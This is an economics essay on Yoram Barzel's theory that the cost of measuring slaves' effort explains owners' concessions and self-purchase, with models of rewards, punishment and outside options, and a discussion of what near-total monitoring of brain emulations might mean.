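# Property rights over a slave's attributes and the cost of measuring effort

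## Slaves who bought themselves, and the question emulated minds raise

In the slave societies of the American South and the West Indies, the law gave owners almost absolute rights over their slaves and gave slaves almost none. A slave could not legally own money. Yet some slaves saved money and bought their freedom from their owners, which was rare but kept happening. The law cannot explain these purchases, since nothing prevented an owner from taking the money and keeping the slave. This is why Yoram Barzel (2012) opens the *Introduction* to his book *Economic Analysis of Property Rights* with them.

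Barzel, an economist at the University of Washington, looks for the answer in what it costs an owner to find out what a slave can do and to make him do it. An owner who cannot cheaply learn how much a slave could produce cannot force all of it out of him, and may end up richer by letting the slave keep a share. Economists can treat the share as a concession, meaning a right or reward that an owner gives because he profits more by giving it than by withholding it. Explaining a concession this way does not excuse slavery, because an owner who sold a man his freedom was charging him for something that had been stolen from him.

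If owners made concessions to slaves because they knew too little about them, then an owner who knew nearly everything would seem to have less reason to make any. A human mind running as software would be the extreme case, since whoever controlled the file could examine it, copy it, or return it to an earlier state.

### The arrangements in question

Chattel slavery is slavery in which the law treats a person as movable property that an owner can buy, sell or leave to heirs. Barzel's chapter *Slavery* (2012) describes forced slavery as a labor contract that lasts for life and gives the owner extensive rights. This is an economist's use of "contract", because the slave agreed to nothing. Barzel also says that forced slavery began with the theft of free people. He distinguishes it from voluntary slavery, which people entered by agreement or by defaulting on a loan for which they had pledged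 themselves, and which was typically shorter. The slaves of the American South and the West Indies were forced slaves.

Manumission is an owner's release of a slave from slavery, with or without payment. It is called self-purchase when the slave pays for his own release. Under self-hire, the slave remains enslaved but finds his own work, supports himself and pays the owner a regular fee. Under the task system, the owner sets a fixed amount of work for the day, and the slave's time is largely his own once he has finished it.

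It is easier to see what these arrangements have in common if we divide ownership of a person into separate rights. *The Future of Slavery*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, treats control over someone's pain, actions and income as distinct property rights. The owner of a galley rower or a cotton picker usually held all three. A slave on self-hire had regained much of the control over his actions and some of his income, but his owner kept the power to hurt him. A slave who bought himself regained all three rights, in the kind of deal Hanson calls ransom.

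Some owners no doubt returned rights to their slaves out of affection, custom or religion. Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, deliberately leaves these motives out. His working assumption is that owners care only about wealth, and so give back a right only when they gain by it. He then asks how much of the record this assumption can explain. He admits that his tests of it are weak, since he had trouble finding evidence independent of the facts that suggested his hypotheses. He also warns that it is risky to draw inferences from one slave society to another. Drawing them from any slave society to a world of emulated minds must be riskier still.

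### Ability, effort and intention

The slave owners Barzel describes faced what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal wants an agent to do some work, but only the agent knows how hard he is trying. Suppose a homeowner hires a painter by the hour, leaves for the office, and returns in the evening to find half the fence painted. The painter knows whether he spent the afternoon in the shade or needed until three o'clock to scrape off the old paint, but the homeowner doesn't. The homeowner could have found out by staying to watch, but he would have lost a day's pay. If he instead offered a fixed price for the whole fence, the painter would have a reason to hurry, but also a reason to apply one coat where he promised two, which nobody would notice until after the winter.

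Unlike a painter, a slave could not turn down a job, but he still knew things that his owner did not. Barzel draws many of his examples from Frederick Law Olmsted, who published his observations of the cotton states in 1861. In one, an overseer rides up and down a long line of field hands. Whenever he reaches one end, the hands at the other end stop working until he turns his horse. Sick slaves hid their pills and said they had swallowed them, because recovering meant going back to the field. Owners could punish slaves severely for either, but only if they found out.

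Barzel defines the policing cost as the cost of finding out a worker's capacity and needs and of enforcing the required work. The term covers several kinds of ignorance, and separating them helps in the comparison with emulated minds.

Ability is what a worker can do, given his strength, skill and health. Effort is how much of that ability he is using at the moment. An owner who looks only at the day's output cannot tell the two apart. A slave who has hoed half a row by noon may be a weak man straining or a strong man taking his time. Whipping the weak man would be useless, while the owner might think the strong man deserved it. The strong man also has a reason to keep looking weak. If his owner sets quotas by what each slave seems able to do, a good day today means a heavier quota tomorrow. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

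Intention is what the worker means to do, such as whether he will stay or run, or whether he will repair the pump or break it. An owner can learn little about it from output. A slave who plans to escape in the autumn may work very well all summer to avoid drawing attention. Barzel points out that slaves had an incentive to break tools when a broken tool meant a rest, and that owners complained constantly of sabotage. One owner told Olmsted that slaves felt no moral duty to obey and did so only as far as they had to to avoid punishment. He knew that he could not infer loyalty from obedience. Barzel's definition of policing cost deals with ability and effort, and intention comes into his paper mostly through examples like these. With emulations, intention may be the hardest of the three to learn.

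### What it would mean to own an emulation

An emulation, or "em", is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. The word comes from computing. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* gives the example of a program that recreates the instruction set and timing of the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, so that the machine's software runs on it unchanged.

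Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make something up, while an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An owner would care about this difference because examining the diary model could reveal only what the model does, not what the person can do or wants.

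In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out in detail what an economy of emulations (ems) might look like, including most of the operations that matter to an owner. Copying an em means loading its state into fresh hardware. The copy starts with the same memories and mental habits as the original, then diverges from it. Saving an em means storing its state at a given moment, which Hanson estimates ems could afford to do at least once every five minutes of their own experience. Resetting an em returns it to a saved state and erases everything it has learned and remembered since.

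Inspection means learning an em's ability, effort or intentions, either from its internal state or from trials on copies. Hanson's book supposes that ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states, and that archived copies could help a court establish what an em had known or intended. His ems also spend time in staged situations that they cannot tell from reality. The owner of an em could run fifty copies through the same morning, leave a door unlocked in half of the runs, and compare what the copies did, which a planter could never do with a slave.

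Having the complete file would not by itself let an owner read the mind. Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when the first ems arrive, so nobody will be able to usefully rearrange one beyond a limited set of tweaks. On that assumption, owners could copy and reset ems from the first day, but for a long time they might not be able to tell from the activity of billions of neurons that an em was planning to escape. Trials on copies get around part of this problem because they require only a record of what each copy did, not an understanding of the brain.

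### How far brain emulation has got

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or fully emulated even a fruit fly's. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest brain map so far, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly and includes more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain say that modeling it remains out of reach. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest volume of human brain tissue mapped down to single connections is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of the brain. Researchers had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it.

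A wiring map also leaves out what the neurons do, and recordings of their activity are incomplete even for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that no one had recorded more than 90 percent of any creature's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The closest attempts covered about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in *C. elegans*, a tiny worm.

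In March 2026 a company called Eon Systems drew millions of views with a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, grooms itself and eats. Social media posts called it an uploaded fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) claims much less. A simplified model of about 140,000 neurons sends a few signals to a simulated body, and separately trained controllers turn those signals into steps. Learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on standards for brain emulation, objected that a body with that much skill built in could make even random signals look like fly behavior. The objection seems right, and Eon Systems does not claim that wiring alone has been shown to produce a fly's full range of behavior. The missing parts are also the ones an owner would most want to examine, because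 a model without learning or changing internal states contains very little that could count as an intention.

Stanford University announced a project in November 2026 to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, which could be confused with an emulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. Functional MRI, one of the project's main methods, measures blood flow and oxygen and does not resolve single neurons. However accurate its predictions, the model would be a simulation, not an emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues use the terms.

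The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) puts full emulations of the fruit fly and zebrafish three to eight years away, and human emulation a few decades away. These dates are guesses by people in the field. The article describes a 2025 report that one of the institute's scientists co-wrote, so the two sources are not independent.

### The question

If owners made concessions because they had poor information, nearly perfect information could remove their reason to make them. Barzel's 1977 paper argues that, in the limiting case of no policing costs, an owner would extract everything a slave could produce beyond what it took to keep him working, and a reward on top of that would be "a contradiction in terms". No planter came near this limit, but the owner of an emulation might.

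According to Hanson's essay, his fellow economist Bryan Caplan holds that standard economics predicts the complete enslavement of all ems, who would be so docile as to lack human personalities. Hanson replies that most em jobs would be complex, and that full control suits complex jobs badly because they depend on motivation, judgment and care. He grants that monitoring gets easier and escape gets harder, the only two trends he can find that favor slavery. *The Age of Em* adds a reason to doubt Caplan's prediction that is unrelated to information. If competition pushes an em's wage down close to the cost of running it, little is left for an owner to take.

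So the disagreement is partly about how much accurate monitoring is worth, and partly about whether rewards did anything besides make up for the lack of it. If a reward served only to draw out effort the owner could not see, he could drop it once he could see that effort. He might still have reason to keep it if the worker thought better with something to gain, or if the worker's plans stayed hidden even when his ability and effort did not. History offers a partial check, because slave owners could measure some kinds of work far more easily than others. If poor information produced concessions, they should have been scarcer where the work was easy to measure.

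## Why legal ownership did not secure all of a slave's labor

A planter who held a bill of sale for a field hand had a legal right to all of the man's strength and skill, but he did not necessarily get the full use of them. Barzel (2012), in *The property rights model*, therefore distinguishes economic rights from legal rights. A person's economic right over an asset is his ability, in expected terms, to consume it or exchange it for something else. A legal right is what the state assigns to him. People want economic rights, and legal rights are one means of getting them. Someone who steals a bicycle and rides it every day has an economic right to it, even though the legal right still belongs to the woman who bought it and can no longer use it.

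The words "in expected terms" make economic rights a matter of degree. In the second chapter of the third edition of *Economic Property Rights*, Barzel and the economist Douglas Allen (2023) measure the strength of a right as the probability that a person's choice about some feature of an asset will take effect. They think perfect rights, with a probability of 1, hardly ever exist, because other people interfere and stopping them takes resources. A bill of sale equally covered a planter's right to sell a man and his right to decide how carefully that man hoed around the young cotton plants. But the probability might have been close to 1 for the sale and nearer to one half for the hoeing when the overseer was at the far end of the field.

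### What an owner leaves unguarded

Barzel treats every asset as a bundle of separately valuable attributes. A slave's attributes included strength, skill, care, honesty and pace of work. An owner bought them all at one price, but some were much harder to measure and control than others.

Barzel and Allen, in *Economic Analysis of Property Rights*, illustrate the consequence with a bin of oranges. The oranges all have the same price but vary in quality, so shoppers squeeze them to find the best ones. The grocer could test every orange and price it separately, but that would cost him more than it brought in, so he tolerates the squeezing. A shopper who picks an unusually good orange gains value that the grocer legally owned but didn't charge for. Barzel says such value is in the public domain, meaning that nobody has secured it because measuring or guarding it costs too much, and anyone willing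 to make the effort can take it.

In the same book's terms, an employee who prints his Christmas letter on the office photocopier is a part owner of the photocopier, because the company finds it too expensive to stop him. By this reasoning, a slave was a part owner of himself. His strength legally belonged to his owner, but he decided from minute to minute how much of it to put into his work, within the limits the overseer could enforce.

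A slave's attributes were much harder to measure than those of a good such as an orange. Allen (2024), in *Yoram Barzel*, describes a slave as a bundle of attributes that were mostly known only to the slave, who could change or disguise them. Barzel and Allen (2023), in *Information Costs*, attribute the whole difficulty to the fact that attributes vary naturally and people also alter them, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the variation comes from each.

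It is odd to call a slave a part owner of his own labor. Allen mentions that Geoffrey Hodgson criticized the economics of property rights in 2015 for devaluing legal rights, and that Barzel published a reply. Hodgson's criticism has some merit when the asset is a person. A slave who gained an hour's rest by working slowly could not defend it in court, and he could not stop his owner from selling his children. But calling him a part owner draws attention to a fact missing from the legal record, which is that a planter who wanted that hour back had to provide either supervision or some kind of reward.

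### An owner who knows everything

Barzel's 1977 paper first imagines an owner without any of these difficulties, who knows exactly what each slave can do and can make him do it at no cost. Let h be the number of hours a slave works in a day. His gross product, GP(h), is the value of what he produces in those hours. His productive consumption, PC(h), is the value of the food, clothing, shelter and medical care that he needs to keep working at that level, and it rises with effort. The difference between them is his net product:

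NP(h) = GP(h) − PC(h)

An owner who cares only about wealth sets the slave's daily working hours, h, to maximize NP(h). He adds hours until the last one produces just enough to cover the extra upkeep it requires. He stops short of twenty-four because, as the slave tires, each extra hour produces less, and eventually nothing.

A free man stops work earlier than a slave of the same strength and skill. He goes home once another hour of work would bring in less than an hour of rest is worth to him, whereas an owner values a slave's rest only as maintenance. A free man also works at a bearable pace, while an owner slows a slave down only to keep him from wearing out too soon. The slave's gross product curve therefore lies above the free man's in Barzel's diagram. The model predicts that a slave will produce more than an equally able free worker and will need more food to do it.

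Allen traces the idea to Barzel's habit of drawing graphs out to their extremes. In the textbook diagram of work and leisure, earnings rise in a straight line, as if the twenty-fourth hour of work in a day were as productive as the first. That assumption is harmless for a clerk choosing between seven hours and eight, but it matters a good deal when one person is driving another to his limit.

Under these assumptions the slave receives only his upkeep, however much he hates the work or wants time off.

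### What ignorance costs

Real owners did not know where these curves lay. For every person he owned, a planter had to guess how much that person could produce and how much he needed. Barzel points out that wrong guesses have different effects depending on their direction. An owner who overestimates a slave's ability, or underestimates his needs, pushes him past what his body can stand, and both of them lose by it. An owner who makes the opposite mistake still loses, but the slave gains. (Some owners avoided guessing at individual ability by setting everyone the same daily quota.)

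Supervision helps an owner detect idleness, but with diminishing returns. The first overseer stops the most obvious idling, while a third or fourth might catch only an occasional pause. A sensible owner stops hiring overseers when another would cost more than the extra work is worth. The rest that slaves still manage to take is income to them, even though no money changes hands. Barzel adds that paying a slave can also be a form of policing, if the payment draws out work more cheaply than another overseer would.

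Suppose that a slave carpenter could produce goods worth 100 a year if someone drove him to his limit, and that his upkeep costs 40.

| | Costless measurement | Supervision | Fixed fee of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Upkeep | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cost of supervision | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Left for the slave | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Left for the owner | 60 | 25 | 35 |

If measuring effort cost nothing, the carpenter would produce 100 and the owner would take the 60 left after 40 for upkeep. In practice, the owner spends 15 on an overseer, the carpenter still holds back some effort, and the owner ends up with 25. Alternatively, he can put the carpenter on self-hire for a fixed fee of 35. The carpenter then produces 95 instead of 100, because he sets his own pace and takes some rest. After spending 40 on his own upkeep and paying the fee, he has 20 left. The owner gets 10 more than under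 supervision by letting the carpenter keep 20 that legally belongs to the owner.

The fee works because it makes the carpenter the residual claimant, the person who keeps whatever is left after fixed payments. If he builds one more table, he keeps its whole price, so nobody needs to watch him build it. Candela (2024), in *Yoram Barzel*, finds the same logic in barbershops. A shop owner cannot easily measure how well a barber knows what each client wants or which conversations to avoid, so barbers often work for a share of the takings. Barzel's general rule is that the harder someone's contribution is to measure, the more likely he is to become the residual claimant. Unlike the carpenter, though, a barber who dislikes his share can take his skills to another shop.

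The owner would like to charge a fee of 55, which would leave the carpenter only his upkeep of 40. To set that fee, he would have to know that the carpenter could earn 95, and an owner with that kind of information would not need a fee. If he guessed too high and charged 65, the carpenter could not cover both the fee and his upkeep, even working at his limit.

The owner could also let the carpenter earn his 20 and then take it, since no court would object, leaving the owner with 55 for the year. But the carpenter would then have little reason to earn so much again, and the owner would presumably go back to supervising him for 25. Ignoring interest, the owner would gain 20 once and lose 10 in every later year, so he would lose overall if the arrangement would otherwise have lasted more than two years after the theft. An owner who expects to deal with the same man for a long time can therefore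 have a reason to keep a promise that nobody can enforce.

This outcome depends on the numbers. If supervision cost only 5 and raised the carpenter's output to 95, the owner would make 50 by supervising him and would not offer the fee.

### Food, clothing and whiskey

A slave carpenter who paid his owner a fee decided for himself what to eat and drink. Most owners, however, made that decision themselves. They housed slaves on the plantation, gave out clothing at intervals and usually distributed food once a week. Barzel asks why owners did not instead give slaves the same value in cash and let them choose what to buy.

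Barzel thinks owners gave slaves rations instead of cash mainly because the two wanted different things from the money. A slave would buy what he enjoyed, while his owner wanted him to consume whatever kept him strong at the lowest price. Another common explanation is that giving everyone the same ration saves trouble. Barzel compares an owner who starved his slaves to a truck owner who will not buy gasoline. A truck owner also does not pay for premium fuel if the engine runs as well on regular. Slaves ate mainly corn where free people ate wheat, and they ate sweet potatoes, which are more nutritious, where free people mostly ate white ones. On some plantations, the driver (the man in charge of the gang) and two other slaves forcibly scrubbed anyone who failed to wash.

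Like a nourishing diet, medical care is poor evidence of an owner's kindness. Southern white women died in childbirth more often than slave women did, yet slave infants died more often than white infants. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, whose 1974 book *Time on the Cross* supplies much of Barzel's data, called this a strange paradox. Barzel explains it by market prices. A slave woman of childbearing age was worth about $400 to $500 and an infant about a tenth as much, so an owner concerned only with wealth would spend far more to save the mother. The prices fit the pattern, though infants die for many reasons unrelated to what an owner will spend.

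Barzel uses whiskey to test his explanation of payment in kind against the idea that rations merely saved trouble. If owners had only wanted to save trouble, they would not have worked so hard to control what slaves bought. Some gave out rations on Wednesday so that slaves would not sell the food for whiskey on Sunday. One planter kept a store that sold slaves goods at wholesale prices, to draw them away from the grog shops. Another plantation's manager sold them flour below cost and had a standing offer to buy out the local liquor sellers for much more than their land was worth. But owners had no reason to object when slaves spent their earnings on extra food, since that made the slaves stronger.

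These cases are strong evidence against the idea that owners were only saving trouble. They are weaker evidence that owners worried about lost output, because an owner who feared fights, thefts or escapes would also have fought the whiskey trade. One owner told Olmsted he was unsure whether to rent out some of his hands again, because they had earned money by overwork, spent it on whiskey, and got into the habit of roaming about and "taking care of themselves". The last part of his complaint suggests that he was worried about more than drink.

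### Buying freedom on credit

Even if owners had perfect information, a slave might have been able to buy himself. In Barzel's analysis, if policing cost nothing and lenders accepted future wages as security on the same terms as any other income, the slave would gain his freedom but live exactly as before.

Suppose the carpenter has twenty working years left and the interest rate is 10 percent. An owner who can extract 60 from him every year will not sell him for less than about 511, the present value of those payments. The carpenter has no savings, so he borrows the 511 to buy his freedom. To repay it in equal installments over twenty years, he must pay 60 a year. He can do that only by producing 100, the most he can, and living on 40, the least he can live on while working that hard. His performance, in Barzel's words, "would not change one iota", but the 60 would go to the lender instead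 of the owner.

Barzel argues that without policing costs, an owner would take everything a slave produced above upkeep, and also that forced slavery would disappear. Both can be true because slaves could always borrow enough to buy their freedom, which would end their legal status as slaves, but the burden would remain as debt. An emulation freed on condition that it repay everything it could ever earn would be in the same position.

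The equivalence covers only work and consumption. Hanson divides ownership into control over pain, actions and income. In those terms, the carpenter with the loan has signed away all of his income and has almost no choice over his actions, but his creditor does not own his body or his children. This difference might matter most to the carpenter, and Barzel's diagram does not show it.

Costly policing changes the result in the slave's favor. An owner who makes only 25 a year from the carpenter loses nothing by selling him for about 213. If the carpenter can keep producing 95 when working for himself, he can pay off that price at 25 a year and keep 30, or pay the full 55 a year and finish in a little more than five years. According to Barzel, some skilled slaves did buy themselves within a decade, which suggests that their prices were well below the value of all they could have produced. But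 a freed man could offer only his future earnings as security, so he would probably have paid more interest than a slaveholder did.

Barzel also uses the comparison with debt to explain voluntary slavery. A man who owed a very large sum could, in principle, have stayed free and paid his creditor out of his wages. Barzel argues that creditors preferred to own him because holding him was cheaper than making sure that he worked and paid. If so, debtors who owed less than everything they could earn should have received milder terms than forced slaves. Barzel finds some support for this in the historian William Westermann's account of debtor slaves in Egypt under the Ptolemies. Their slavery generally ended when the debt was paid, and custom prohibited selling them abroad. But Westermann mostly does not distinguish voluntary from forced slaves in his work on Greece and Rome, which makes the wider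 comparison shaky.

### Did slaves really produce more?

Barzel's main statistical evidence comes from Fogel and Engerman, who calculated that southern slave farms were 28 percent more efficient than southern free farms. They measured efficiency as total factor productivity, which is a farm's output divided by a combined index of its land, labor and capital. They also calculated that slaves consumed over 10 percent more calories than free people, even though free people had higher incomes and, as Barzel notes, could be expected to buy more calories. Barzel says these findings strongly confirm his two predictions.

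He has no patience, however, with the conclusions that Fogel and Engerman drew. They praised the plantation as a superior form of organization and credited slaves with something like a Protestant work ethic. Barzel replies that the special quality of plantation labor was simply "slave quality", which white slaves would have shown too and which freed people had no wish to keep up. He also shows how harder work can pass for better organization. Suppose, quite arbitrarily, that a slave works twice as hard as a free man, and that s is the share of slaves in a farm's labor force. Labor accounts for 0.58 of all inputs in Fogel and Engerman's index. If the index counts a slave as one worker when he does the work of two, it overstates the farm's productivity by a factor of

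(2s + (1 − s))^0.58

The factor is 1.06 for farms with up to ten people, where 11 percent of the workers were slaves, and 1.47 for those with more than a hundred, where 95 percent were slaves. Large plantations could therefore look much more efficient than small farms without being better run, because the slaves on them were working harder.

Other economists doubted the numbers themselves. Barzel writes that David and Temin, in *Slavery: The Progressive Institution?* (1974), and Gavin Wright, in *Reckoning with Slavery* (1976), a collection by critics of *Time on the Cross*, gave reasons to think the efficiency findings were biased. Wright also disputed the claim that large plantations gained from their size, an objection Barzel found even less persuasive. In a review essay also titled *Time on the Cross*, Weiss quotes David and other critics as saying the book was "simply shot through with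 egregious errors".

Barzel answers in a footnote that David, Temin and Wright never recalculated the whole comparison to show that their corrections would reverse the result. That is a fair defense of the claim that slave farms were ahead, but a weaker defense of the 28 percent figure, since a bias too small to reverse the result could still account for much of it.

Econlib's overview of the debate reports that economic historians now agree that slavery raised the output of cotton and other products, though only marginally. According to the overview, Fogel and Engerman at first gave much of the credit to rewards. In 1981 the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea pointed out that this could not be right, because a free farm can offer rewards too. The extra output had to come from something free employers could not use, which left force. Fogel and Engerman later emphasized gang labor, in which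 they estimated that a slave did as much in about 35 minutes as a free farmer did in an hour. If that figure replaces the arbitrary doubling in Barzel's formula, a farm worked entirely by slaves would appear about 37 percent more productive than a free farm even if it were no better organized, which is more than enough to account for the 28 percent.

According to Econlib, former slaves supplied almost one-third less labor once they were free after the Civil War. Women and children left the fields, and old people no longer had to work. Barzel's curves predict this drop when people whose rest had been given no weight become able to choose it. The finding does not depend on the disputed efficiency and diet figures, and it seems to support his model better than the efficiency figures do. Sutch, one of the two economists behind it, had written for the critics' collection.

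Higher output, a heavier diet and the retreat from field work all suggest that owners pushed slaves harder than free people would choose to work, but they don't directly show that owners made concessions. Owners could have pushed slaves this hard without ever letting them keep any money. To show that owners made concessions because measurement was expensive, Barzel has to rely on scattered cases, and his admission that his tests are weak matters most here.

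Once policing is costly, Barzel no longer expects slaves to outproduce free workers at every kind of work. He expects slavery to have lasted only where slaves were worth more than free workers after the cost of policing them, because elsewhere owners would have done better to sell slaves their freedom. High productivity figures for slave farms would then partly reflect which jobs still had slaves in them. This also makes the theory difficult to disprove, because high output at a task can be taken to show that slavery suited it, and low output to show that owners should have been letting those slaves go. A test would require knowing which kinds of work were easy to police without inferring this from how owners treated the workers.

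## Punishment, reward and how accurately effort is observed

Economists have sorted slaves' jobs in two ways that could provide such a test of Barzel's theory. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, sorts them by whether they depend more on effort or on care, and argues that pain produces effort but makes work less careful. Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *Slavery and information*, sorts them by how well an owner can tell whether a slave has worked hard. Digging comes near one end of both rankings and skilled craft near the other, so the historical record often fits both. If an owner's information suddenly improves, Dari-Mattiacci's theory implies that he will switch from rewards to threats, while Fenoaltea's implies that he may have to go on rewarding his craftsmen however well he can observe their work.

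### Fear and careful work

Fenoaltea's argument rests on psychology. The threat of pain, like anger, raises arousal, the body's level of alertness and tension. High arousal helps people with heavy physical work but not with work that takes thought. Fenoaltea's most dramatic example is the economist Tibor Scitovsky's claim that no more than 20 to 25 percent of men under attack manage to fire their rifles, despite their training. The figure resembles S. L. A. Marshall's estimate for American infantry in the Second World War, which later historians have disputed. And slaves hoeing a field were not under fire. But it is easy to believe that fear makes careful work harder.

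Every job takes both effort and care. Fenoaltea calls a job effort-intensive or care-intensive by comparing the proportions of the two, as economists do when they call an industry labor-intensive or capital-intensive.

Pain also gives a slave a grudge, and the damage he can do depends on what he works with. American slaves in 1860 worked with about $600 of land, buildings, livestock and equipment each, but most of that was land, which a resentful man cannot easily ruin. Fenoaltea puts the part that needed careful handling at about $200, a quarter of the average slave's price. A Roman slave in an established vineyard tended about five iugera, or roughly three acres. Planting and improving it cost about 10,000 sesterces, around five times the slave's price, and he could damage the vines when he pruned them. Fenoaltea thinks this difference is why slave plantations did better with New World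 crops than with vines and olives.

The mines at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, had the same division within a single workplace. Unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. The gold mines of the Chocó, in Colombia, look like an exception, because many slave miners there gained their freedom. Fenoaltea replies that these were placer mines, where separating gold from loose gravel takes care more than effort. He makes a similar point about galleys, where the best arrangement of oars required skill as well as effort, which was one reason for using free crews. Both replies are plausible, but the distinction between effort and care is so flexible that someone determined to save the theory could find care in almost any job whose workers got rewards.

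Fenoaltea's model allows supervision to cost more in some jobs than in others. But fear harms careful work regardless of how much the supervisor can see. For example, if a carpenter's hands shake from fear, watching him more closely will not steady them.

### A signal that is sometimes wrong

Dari-Mattiacci explains the same pattern by the owner's information about effort. In his model, the owner cannot see effort directly and relies on a signal, such as the size of a heap of earth or a customer's complaint. Signal quality, q, is the probability that the signal correctly shows whether the slave made an effort. The signal is always right when q = 1 and no better than a coin toss when q = 0.5.

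Suppose that the slave either makes an effort or doesn't, and that making it costs him 1, in whatever units measure his discomfort. The owner promises a reward R whenever the signal is good. A slave who works gets a good signal with probability q, so he can expect qR − 1. If he idles, he gets a good signal only by mistake, with probability 1 − q, and can expect (1 − q)R. He will work if

qR − 1 ≥ (1 − q)R

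which means that the reward has to be at least

R = 1/(2q − 1)

Now suppose the owner threatens a punishment P whenever the signal is bad. A slave who works still suffers it when the signal is wrong, so his expected payoff is −(1 − q)P − 1. An idle slave's expected payoff is −qP. The minimum punishment that makes working worthwhile is again P = 1/(2q − 1).

Although the reward and the punishment are the same size, they do not cost the owner the same amount, because he delivers them on different occasions. Either one gets the slave to work, so the signal is good with probability q and bad with probability 1 − q. An owner who uses rewards therefore pays out most of the time, at an expected cost of

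q/(2q − 1)

An owner who uses threats has to act only when the signal is wrong. Let k be the cost to him of inflicting one unit of punishment, compared with the cost of giving one unit of reward. A badly whipped man may miss several days' work or run away, and his scars may lower his price, so k could be well above 1. The expected cost of punishing is

k(1 − q)/(2q − 1)

Punishment is therefore cheaper whenever k is less than q/(1 − q). If k = 3, the owner switches at q = 0.75.

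| Signal quality (q) | Smallest reward or punishment that works | Expected cost of rewards | Expected cost of punishments (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Errors make larger rewards and punishments necessary because they weaken the connection between what the slave does and what happens to him. At q = 0.9, working raises his chance of a reward from 10 percent to 90 percent. At q = 0.6, it raises it only from 40 percent to 60 percent, so the reward must be five times the cost of the effort to make working worthwhile. Errors also force an owner who uses punishment to carry out his threat more often, against 40 percent of the slaves who worked instead of 10 percent. The cost of punishing therefore rises sixteenfold between the top and bottom rows, while the cost of rewarding does not quite triple.

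At q = 0.6, a slave working for rewards can expect to receive 3, which is 2 more than it takes to compensate him for his effort. He gains this much only because his owner observes effort so inaccurately. At q = 0.9 he would gain only 0.125 from rewards, and the owner would prefer to threaten him, which leaves him 1.125 worse off than if he had neither worked nor been threatened. At q = 0.75 the owner is indifferent between the two methods, but the slave gains 0.5 under rewards and loses 1.5 under threats. A slightly more accurate signal would then lead the owner to switch from rewards to threats, leaving the owner barely better off and the slave 2 worse off.

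Xu Lee (2019), in *Costly Rewards and Punishments*, derives the same switching point in a more general model, where effort raises the chance of a good outcome. Her examples come mostly from schools, families and firms. She too finds that workers can become worse off when results reflect their effort more clearly, because the employer replaces rewards with punishments.

Dari-Mattiacci reports that slaves whose work was hard to judge had better chances of manumission in both Rome and the Atlantic world. This fits his model, but it also fits Fenoaltea's account, because careful work is often hard to judge. An owner may not learn how well a slave has pruned a vine until the next harvest, and even then the weather could be to blame for a poor crop. At Potosí, anyone could count the loads of ore a man carried, but judging a pickman's work at the seam meant going down the mine.

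To separate the two theories, a historian would need careful work that an owner could judge at a glance, such as engraving a seal, or heavy work that nobody could watch. According to Fenoaltea, turpentine farms were the last places in the South, apart from prison gangs, to drive workers with pain, long after slavery had formally ended. This case does not settle much, because turpentine work only partly fits the second description. The men worked scattered through pine forests, where an overseer could not watch them all, but he could check their fresh cuts on the trees the next day.

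### Somewhere else to go

The slave in these formulas cannot leave. Chwe's (1990) model in *Why Were Workers Whipped?* centers on a worker's outside option, which is whatever he could expect if he left. The model implies that employers inflict pain on workers whose outside options are bad. Chwe uses this to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child laborers but not adult ones. An adult weaver could take his skills to another mill, while a child whose parents had sent him to the mill mostly could not. Effort is also hidden in Chwe's model, but two workers whose effort is equally hidden may be treated very differently because their outside options differ.

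In Xu Lee's model, with q = 0.9 and k = 3, an owner spends 0.375 on threatening a slave who cannot escape. Suppose instead that the slave could escape to a life worth 0 to him, the same as doing nothing for no pay. Threats alone would leave him with −1.125, so he would escape. The cheapest way to keep him working is then a reward of 1.125 for a good signal and a punishment of 0.125 for a bad one. This costs the owner 1.05, nearly three times as much, although he observes effort just as accurately. If escape were worth more than 0.125 to the slave, the owner would stop using punishment.

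Running away also matters in the model of rebel recruitment described in *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman 2010). Able people have good outside options and will run away if a leader coerces them, so only the less able will fight under threats. If punishing people costs as much as rewarding them, the leader always prefers to pay the able ones. With equal costs (k = 1), Dari-Mattiacci's formula instead makes punishment cheaper for any signal better than a coin toss. The results differ because Dari-Mattiacci's slave is already captive, whereas Blattman's rebel leader is choosing whom to recruit and could lose them.

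Chwe takes the outside option as given, but slave owners worked hard to make it worse. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) builds its model around this. The employer first invests in "guns", meaning guards, patrols and anything else that hurts a worker who refuses the job. A worker whose outside option would have been worth ū gets only ū − g if he refuses, where g is the amount of guns. If he accepts, he chooses an effort level a between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the work succeeds. The employer sees only success or failure. He usually punishes failure and never pays for it, and he may pay for success.

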